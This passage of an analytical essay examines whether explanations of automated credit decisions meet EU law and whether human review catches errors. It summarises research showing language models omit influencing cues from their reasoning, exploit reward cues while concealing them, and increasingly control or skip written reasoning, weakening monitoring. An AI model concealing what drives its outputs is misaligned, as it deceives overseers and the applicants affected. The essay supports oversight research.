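Even a perfectly faithful explanation cannot establish that the missing contract was a fair reason to refuse the loan. The article also cites studies in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Loan applicants are unlikely to understand this output any better.

A justification alone can be reasonable without giving the real reason for a decision. Suppose the employee confirmed the refusal within seconds because the score was 0.50. When the applicant complains, the bank writes that the contract was due to end in four months, which made repayment uncertain. That could be a lawful reason to refuse a loan, but it played no part in this refusal. The applicant might waste effort proving that their employer had renewed the contract. If the model had lowered the score because of the applicant's age, the letter would leave out the best ground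 for a challenge.

The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. A judge who signs a judgment adopts its reasons, and a higher court can examine whether they support the result. But the reasons in a letter have no effect on how the model scores the next applicant.

If the decision is automated, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rules out such a letter, because reasons the bank thought of later are not the procedure and principles "actually applied". If an employee played a real part in the decision, the Consumer Credit Directive still requires the bank to explain the logic of the automated processing and how it affected the decision, which also means describing what happened.

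*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* does not discuss this ruling, but its conclusion is more compatible with the ruling than its title suggests. The article argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, but it would let the bank leave the model's exact workings undisclosed if the bank described how the model fits into the decision procedure. The Court does not require the bank to disclose a formula either, but it does require the bank to explain accurately how it used the applicant's data.

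Some statements about the loan model are true whatever the comparison group: it used income and contract status, the missing contract did not raise the score, and a permanent contract would have brought the score to 0.80. Anyone with access to the model can verify the last statement by running the model on the changed application, even if it is a black box, although the bank cannot promise that the result will hold if other facts change too. Bordt and colleagues might reply that the Court is asking for the impossible, since a complex model has no single true reason for its output. That would be so if "actually applied" required the bank to give each input its one correct share of the result, but the statements above do not depend on such shares.

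Percentages, by contrast, depend on the comparison group. If the bank adds up the sizes of the two SHAP values and reports the contract's share of the total, that share is 31% with the first comparison group in the table above, 50% with the next and 59% with the last. The bank should either leave such percentages out of its letter or identify the comparison group it used.

Once the bank has accurately described the model's part in the decision, it can justify the refusal by explaining why contract status is relevant to repayment and why the employee found no good reason to approve the loan anyway. The applicant can then dispute both the facts and the reasoning, knowing that these were the real grounds for the refusal.

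## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning serve as the explanation?

A language model can write the letter to the loan applicant in seconds, with reasons that read like an experienced loan officer's. The bank doesn't have to compute SHAP values or search for counterfactuals, and the text costs almost nothing. Veldanda (2026) observes in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* that organisations increasingly use such models both to make decisions and to explain them.

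Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the whole application and recommends approval or refusal. The high-risk rules still apply because the purpose is still to assess creditworthiness. For this applicant, the model recommends refusal and adds a rationale, which is text giving reasons for its own output: "Income is high, but the contract ends in four months and the file shows no later work."

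The employee can confirm all of this from the file. But the rationale is faithful only if these facts produced the recommendation, and the bank has no short formula to check this against.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning can influence the answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and developers now train many models to produce a long one.

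Reasons that the model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer. If the bank's system outputs "refuse" and then generates a justification, the refusal is already in the text that the model is continuing. The justification may still be accurate, but it would probably sound just as confident if it were not.

Even reasoning that a model writes before its answer may have little effect on that answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably from task to task. Other researchers have found internal signs that models often settle on an answer early and then continue generating reasoning.

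### Testing with a planted cue

The standard test of a rationale plants an influence that the researchers know about:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
4. Check whether the stated reasons mention the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the number of cases that mention the cue, divided by the number in which the cue changed the answer.

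The bank could run this test itself by taking 100 applications that the model recommends approving and adding the line "The branch manager would refuse this one" to each. If 20 recommendations change to refusal and five of those 20 rationales mention the manager, the rate is 25%. The other 15 rationales would cite the applicant's income or contract, even though the model had recommended approval with the same income and contract before the line was added.

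A rationale is incomplete if it leaves out a cue that influenced the model's output, but one that mentions the cue could still be wrong about the rest.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they added features to the prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, that shifted the models' answers but that the models did not mention in their reasoning. Veldanda reports that on questions about social stereotypes, the models often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype that had influenced it.

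Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The study also covered training that rewarded models for exploiting cues. The models increasingly used the cues but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

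### Results from 2026

Those models are now old, but Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice exam questions and six kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong answer. The cues changed 10,276 answers. On average, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the cue more often.

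The rate also depended on the cue. Young left one kind, a reordering of the answer options, out of this comparison.

| What the cue told the model | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer was right | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question marked this answer as correct | 69.9% |
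| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

This is a problem for a bank because loan files often contain earlier assessments and colleagues' opinions, which resemble the two cues whose influence was least often mentioned in the reasoning.

For the professor cue, the result also depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. The 53.9% comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor, while a method that started with a search for key phrases gave 97.3%. A model can mention an opinion in its reasoning, say it will assess the question independently, and still arrive at that opinion. An employee who read "the manager suggests refusal, but I will assess the file on its merits" would probably conclude that the manager's suggestion had made no difference.

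DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes this partly to more explicit cues and a different way of judging whether the model acknowledged them. A supplier's claim that its model is "75% faithful" would therefore mean little without the details of the test.

Bank employees and applicants may never see a model's reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for cue-related words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. In 55.4% of cases where a model had followed a misleading cue, such words appeared only in the reasoning. In 11.8%, they appeared in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed cues in 819 cases, and none of its answers contained a matching word.

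These figures are rough, partly because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to the cue. The questions also asked for one of four options, not an explanation, so some answers may have been too short to mention the cue. Still, a bank that bases its letters on final answers has reason to worry that they will omit an influence mentioned only in the reasoning.

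Suppliers often withhold that reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary can leave out influences that the original reasoning mentioned. Suppliers also don't publish enough for customers to judge the risk. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should disclose, including faithfulness, and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covers all four.

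### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when a model cannot reach its answer without it. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes an earlier experiment in which eleven models readily followed simple cues but wrote out their reasoning when using the cue required real computation. But the influences that matter most in a loan refusal tend to be simple, such as a foreign-sounding name or a manager's remark, and a model needs no computation to react to them.

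Models also need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.) in December 2026. The paper reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

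*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes one of the tests, in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems that would take about six. Lending is a different task from mathematics, but a model with this ability may well be able to weigh one applicant's payslips and contract without writing anything down. If so, the reasons it does write may have played no part in its recommendation.

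The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The result covers only models given such an instruction, and the institute gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. It still matters to deployers, because if the bank instructs its model never to mention age, the rationales may stop mentioning age while the recommendations continue to depend on it.

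The trend seems to follow from the way developers improve models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the same two abilities, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The bank therefore cannot assume that an upgrade will make rationales more faithful, and it should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

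### Different reasons for different groups

A model might also justify the same decision better for some people than for others. In a study from May 2026, Veldanda gave five language models 80 invented cases from hiring, medicine, credit and criminal justice. The two versions of each case differed only in a detail, such as the person's name, that suggested a different sex, ethnicity, age or religion. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it.

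The main result is that explanations differed significantly within the pairs on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. This does not show that the group matters, because Veldanda tested whether the size of the difference was above zero, and any two texts that are not identical differ by some amount. The study needed to compare these differences with those for pairs of names from the same group, but it reports no such pairs.

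The direction of the differences is more informative:

- Women received explanations that were 17.3 words longer than men's on average, with 1.25 more distinct reasons.
- Muslims received 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than Christians. Their explanations were also 14.2 words shorter, but that difference was not statistically significant.
- Differences by ethnicity and age were small and not significant.

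The result for religion comes from only eight cases, each run on five models. Four of 25 such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce about one. This is enough reason for a bank to check its own letters, but not enough to show that language models in general give Muslims worse explanations.

Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another in the same situation. Veldanda tried instructing two models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, but neither instruction significantly reduced differences in length or tone.

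Veldanda discusses these results under Article 13 of the AI Act, but Article 86 is the relevant provision for an applicant's letter. Article 86 applies to each letter separately, and a ten-word letter would probably not satisfy it. If the short letters went mainly to one religious or ethnic group, the bank might also be in breach of discrimination law.

### The case for rationales

Cue tests focus on failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests become less useful as models improve and fewer cues mislead them. They propose instead judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

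In their experiment, a second model sees one case and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicted 70% of the bank model's recommendations correctly without rationales and 79% with them, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

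Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than the explanations that other models, even stronger ones, gave for the same answers. This suggests a model's account of itself contains some information an outsider lacks.

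However, even the best explanations left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected, and between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men, so the principle it had cited, though respectable and easy to understand, did not describe its behavior.

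When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead about education and occupation than about sex, race or age, so these failures were not mainly about hiding prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. This is only partly reassuring for a lender, since the letter has to explain how income and employment affected the decision.

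*Monitoring Monitorability* provides some further support. It finds that leading models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that a monitor catches more misbehaviour when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. But reasoning that helps a monitor catch a problem may still not be accurate enough to give an applicant as the reason for a refusal.

Rationales also have a practical advantage over SHAP values because they contain claims an employee can check against the file. If the contract ends in four months according to the rationale but the document gives a later date, the employee has found an error that matters, whether or not the rationale is faithful.

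A further defence is that people do not give fully faithful reasons either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. A loan officer could similarly refuse someone because of their accent and sincerely cite the contract as the reason.

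This is a good reason not to demand perfect faithfulness from a model. A model is even easier to examine in one respect, because the bank can run it again with a different name on the application, whereas an employee who has seen the file cannot unsee it. But an employee who signs a refusal takes responsibility for its reasons, and a manager can question them about the case. Nobody has taken responsibility for a model's rationale until an employee adopts it. A model's blind spot can also affect applicants at every bank that uses it, rather than only the files one employee handles.

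### Which uses are defensible

The AI Act neither mentions nor prohibits rationales, so whether the bank can use one depends on what it claims the rationale is. The bank should not send the applicant an unverified rationale as its explanation under Article 86, because the main elements of the decision are the ones that led to it, and a rationale may omit or replace them. If the refusal is solely automated, the GDPR also requires the bank to explain the procedure "actually applied", and a justification that the model generated after its answer is poor evidence of that procedure.

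A rationale is also no defence against a claim of discrimination, because the applicant's age may have affected the recommendation even if the rationale never mentions it. To check, the bank should change the age on the application, leave everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. It should run both versions several times, since language models can give different answers to the same question. The same method produces a counterfactual for the letter. If the model recommended refusal in all 20 runs on the real application and approval in 19 out of 20 with a permanent contract, the bank can truthfully report that the contract made the difference in its tests.

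Showing the rationale to the employee is easier to defend, provided that they have other means of interpreting the recommendation. Labelling it "Reasons for refusal" on the screen invites the kind of misinterpretation that Article 14 is meant to prevent. A clumsier but accurate label is "Text generated by the model in support of its recommendation, which may omit what influenced it". The provider should give the same warning in the instructions for use, together with the results of its own cue tests.

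The employee may also adopt a reason from the model's rationale after examining the payslips and the contract. The bank can then give it as the employee's own reason, but the letter must still disclose that a model recommended refusal.

The safest approach is to avoid asking the language model to explain itself. Suppose the bank keeps its original scoring model and uses a language model only to word the letter. If the language model receives just the application and the refusal, any reasons it gives will be guesses, because it did not calculate the 0.50. The bank should give it the score, the threshold, the verified counterfactual and the employee's note, and instruct it to add nothing. Someone still has to check the draft against those facts before the bank sends it, because a plausible extra reason would be easy to miss.

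## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Experiments published since 2020 suggest that explanations mostly don't help reviewers catch wrong decisions. Explanations tend to make people follow a system more often, whether it is right or wrong. They help people catch errors mainly when they make an output easy to check. An employee who sees "contract: −0.125" next to the loan applicant's score may become more willing to confirm the refusal, but no better at noticing that the bank recorded the wrong contract status.

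### Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance

Three outcomes matter here, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse:

- Accuracy is how often the person reaches the right decision with the system's help.
- Overreliance is how often the person follows the system when it is wrong.
- Underreliance is how often the person rejects the system's output when it is right.

Overreliance is similar to automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help reviewers stay aware of. The term "overreliance" describes only what people did, regardless of their reasons.

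As a made-up example, suppose the bank tests its employee on 100 old applications for which it knows the right decision. The model's recommendation is right in 80 of them and wrong in 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations that the employee follows | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations that the employee follows | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
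| Accuracy | 78% | 80% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% |

The employee's accuracy rises, but they now catch only four of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of six, and they are no more accurate than the model alone. A bank that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had improved its review.

Asking employees whether they trust the system or like its explanations is an even worse test. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy, and people can say they trust it without acting on that trust. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, therefore measured participants' trust separately from how often they used the system's predictions.

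### More agreement, but not more accuracy

Several early studies, including one on loan defaults, found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anyone who followed it more often would improve. Their own experiment used tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 people in each condition passed the screening.

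On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI made no significant difference (88%). Explanations didn't significantly help in the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, two opposite effects that weren't visible in the averages. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did somewhat better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. The team analysed 409 written answers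 about how participants had used the AI, and only 17 mentioned doing this.

### Making people think first

If people don't engage with explanations, the software could make them think before it shows the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own decision first.

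People choosing which ingredient to remove followed the AI's wrong advice in 64% of cases when they saw it immediately, and in 48% when they had to click, wait or decide first. These three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

On the same questions, people without any AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people who had to click, wait or decide first and 8% for people who saw the advice immediately. Across all the questions, though, participants with AI were right 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% for those without it. Everyone who had AI advice could also see explanations, so these results show the effects of the AI and the delay, but not of the explanations.

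The experiment is also good evidence against using trust as a measure. People who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but not significantly more likely to follow its right ones.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task itself, following the system is tempting. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

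In the first study, some participants saw only the exit that the AI suggested. Others also saw its path highlighted on the maze, so they could check whether it crossed a wall. The AI was wrong in a fifth of the test mazes. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no noticeable difference to overreliance. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve alone, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

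People overrelied on the AI more when it wrote out the path as "left, left, up, right, down" than when it highlighted the same path. With the written path, they overrelied about as much as with no explanation. In a further study with 114 people, paying more for correct answers reduced overreliance.

This fits the loan case well. An employee can't easily check "contract: −0.125", because the file doesn't show what the right figure would be. With a note that the contract field was empty and that the model therefore treated the applicant as having no permanent contract, the employee could check the application in seconds. The highlighted path helped for the same reason, since participants already had everything they needed to see that it was wrong. But such explanations only help reviewers catch errors that are visible in the file. They would not help if the model gave too much weight to a correctly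 recorded fact.

### Explanations written by language models

An employee can check a language model's rationale against the file, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that people will do this unprompted. The researchers asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

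| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the team had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. The useful comparison is therefore down each column. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

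Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. With an explanation but no sources, right answers scored 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51. A bank that asked its staff to rate a model's rationales could therefore get ratings as high for a model that was often wrong as for one that was usually right.

Sources helped less than they might have, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open any. This difference may be because more careful people are more likely to open sources. The sources in the experiment were also real and mostly relevant, which is not guaranteed when a language model supplies them.

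Contradictions in some explanations helped people notice wrong answers. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. A supplier who makes a model's rationales more fluent and coherent, without making its recommendations more accurate, could therefore make errors harder to notice.

For the bank, the equivalent of a source would be a link from "the contract ends in four months" to the relevant page of the contract, which would let the employee check the date quickly.

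### Bankers and recruiters with a discriminatory AI

The most relevant experiment for the loan case comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to lend to or hire.

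The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The team used their results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among its inputs, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" AI left out both. The professionals worked with one of these or with no AI. Those with AI saw a grade for each applicant and LIME's calculation of how each characteristic contributed to it.

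The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. But this weak influence was enough to change the pattern of their decisions. They favoured women when they worked without AI. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

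This happened although the team had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and had shown them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality. Because both AI groups saw explanations, the experiment cannot establish whether explanations reduced or increased discrimination. It does show that displaying a discriminatory factor with a warning is not enough to make professionals correct for it.

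Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants would mostly have earned more by following either AI, yet those with AI earned no more than those without it. This aversion is not reassuring, because participants underused good advice and were still influenced by discriminatory advice.

The experiment may understate how well oversight can work, because it paid people according to how well their chosen applicants performed or how much they repaid, and did not reward them for avoiding discrimination. A bank can set different priorities. In follow-up interviews, though, participants who saw a conflict between their company's interests and their own idea of fairness put the company first. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact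 of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases, and no longer relying on individuals alone.

There is little other evidence to compare with this experiment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment, think combining human experience with AI could help reduce bias, but note that few studies have compared the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by both together. Whether reviewers reduce or add to discrimination probably depends on their own preferences as well as on how biased the system is, so a bank cannot assume its staff would behave like the professionals in the experiment.

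### Comparing people and AI with the better of the two

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments on whether people working with AI do better than either would alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

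A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), also finds a shortfall. It uses AI agents to find studies, extract the results and update the estimate as research appears, with little human involvement. In October 2026 it estimated the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the estimates don't prove that the combination has got worse over time.

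Both figures use a demanding comparison, because they measure the combination against the better of the person or the AI working alone. If a model is right in 90% of cases, an employee in 70% and the two together in 85%, the combination falls short of the model even though the employee has improved by 15 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations brought gains where people outperformed the AI and losses where the AI outperformed people.

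A loan review includes both kinds of task. A model trained on many past loans is likely to be better than an employee at estimating how often people with a given income repay. The employee is better at finding out whether this applicant's contract has been renewed. On this evidence, asking the employee to second-guess the estimate would do more harm than good, but asking them to check facts the model lacks could help.

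### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that laws should stop treating human review as a remedy for bad systems. Green examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some stress that people must keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

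Green first objects that people lack the skill these policies assume. London police officers judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Many US judges instead overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They were often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same risk score. Green argues that explanations do not solve the problem, because they can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

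This leads to the second objection, that people may accept a system they would otherwise reject if they believe a reviewer will catch its errors. Blame for the errors then falls on front-line staff, who did not choose the system and can do little about its faults.

Green illustrates this with a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges to use their discretion, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it only supports decisions judges would have made anyway. It can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and then its errors matter.

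The same dilemma applies to the loan. If the bank tells the applicant that the employee would have refused them regardless of the score of 0.50, it is hard to see why the bank needs the model. If the score did affect the decision, the employee's signature does not make the score accurate.

Green opposes handing government decisions over to machines. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

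This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a law that relies on human review alone, because the Act also requires providers to manage risks and test their systems for accuracy and discriminatory impacts. But the Act's impact assessment only requires the bank to describe its oversight, not to show that it works. Assuming that oversight works is the kind of assumption Green criticises. Public approval may be too much to ask for every private lender's software, but it is reasonable to ask any organisation for evidence that its reviewers can do what it says they do.

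### A trial in which review worked

Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a child protection tool. A later trial of a similar tool is the best evidence against the claim that people cannot correct such errors. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

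The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. For 17 months, the workers could see scores only for randomly selected families. The trial covered 4,681 children, whose records the researchers linked to statewide hospital data.

Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, but that result is only just significant (p = 0.046) and needs to be replicated elsewhere. Workers became better at choosing which families to visit. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the score had been available. The number of investigations did not rise, and workers did not simply investigate more high-scoring children.

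Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically test the algorithm without people. They estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone, on both children's safety and fairness between groups. This estimate is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, but it contrasts with the average result in the meta-analyses.

Workers never received an explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low. Several other conditions may account for the success:

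- They knew things that the model did not. The tool relied mainly on a family's history with the authorities, and the new allegation was not one of its inputs.
- They heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score.
- They knew what kind of data the tool used and what it predicted. Their training included examples in which the score alone would have led to the wrong decision.
- They discussed each case in teams of about five and had to reach a unanimous decision.

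Notes from the meetings suggest that the score changed what workers paid attention to. With the tool, they were more likely to discuss other children in the family, custody, and how circumstances had changed. The gains were greatest in complex cases and when workers expressed uncertainty. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

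The trial varied only access to the score, so its results don't show which of these conditions mattered. It also addresses only half of Green's argument. It tested whether a reasonably accurate tool would help people decide, but not whether the same workers would have noticed a seriously flawed or discriminatory one. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that many professionals would not correct for such a tool.

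### How far the results carry over to a bank

Many of these experiments used online workers and artificial tasks. Those with loan applications are closer to the bank's work, but still much simpler. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each applicant from a table of 11 facts and a short description. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared four types of explanation, including Shapley values and counterfactuals. Each participant practised on eight applications and then decided eight more, whereas a bank employee may handle that many in a morning, every day for years.

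An employee's reliance on a model may change over time. They could learn where the model tends to fail, or stop checking its output because it is usually right. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that measure such changes, which a single short session cannot capture.

Errors are probably harder to catch at the bank than in the laboratory, for two reasons. First, the simulated systems were wrong often (in a fifth of the mazes, a quarter of the meals and half of Theta's answers), and people find it harder to stay alert for rare errors. Second, Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right. The bank's employee rarely gets such feedback, and never for refused applicants. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained about not getting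 such feedback.

Experiments also need a right answer to count errors against, and in discrimination cases there may not be an agreed one. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a reviewer who protects a job candidate's rights has to apply EU non-discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, rather than the statistical definition of fairness chosen by the provider. This makes it difficult to tell whether the system unduly influenced the reviewer.

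In another respect, laboratory studies underestimate what a reviewer can do. Participants usually see only what the AI sees, so they can't check its output against other information. The bank employee can read the contract, phone the applicant or ask a colleague. This advantage disappears if the bank shows the employee only the score and the model's inputs, or allows no time to check anything else.

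Some decisions may be easier to check at a benefits office than at a bank. An official can use documents to establish whether a claimant's income is below a legal limit, whereas nobody can look up whether a loan applicant will repay. Predictions of fraud are more like credit scores, and officials reviewing them would face the same difficulties as the bank's employee.

Neither of the two large studies of professionals isolated the effect of explanations. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone who received AI advice also saw explanations, while no one in the Colorado trial saw any. The evidence that explanations increase agreement with wrong outputs therefore comes from online participants. A bank that expects its staff to respond differently would have to test whether they do.

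## Can one decision record serve regulators, reviewers and applicants?

One decision record can supply the facts for all three, but each needs a separate document based on it. A decision record is the stored file on one decision. It contains the system's inputs and outputs, what the reviewer did, and why. In the loan case, the financial supervisor, the bank employee and the applicant all need to know that the score was 0.50 and the threshold was 0.60. Their other needs differ so much that a page written for one would be of little use to the others.

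The AI Act requires logs, human oversight and explanations, but it does not require the bank to connect them in a single record of this kind. If the score is in the vendor's log, the employee's note is in an email and the letter is in a customer database, the bank may be unable to reconstruct the refusal a year later.

### What each reader needs

A regulator needs evidence from many cases. Suppose the bank's records for one year include 1,000 low earners with permanent contracts, who scored 0.40, and 1,000 high earners without permanent contracts, who scored 0.50. Employees approved 100 of the low earners but only 20 of the high earners, although the high earners had better scores. Each of the 980 refusals of high earners may come with a sensible note, but together the decisions suggest that staff penalise temporary work more heavily than the model does. A regulator can find this pattern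 only if every record has the same fields. The regulator also needs a way to test the model to find out whether it adds to the problem.

The employee has a few minutes to review one file. They need to know what would show that this 0.50 is wrong, such as a contract field that does not match the applicant's documents. It also helps to remind them that the model has no input for years of steady temporary work.

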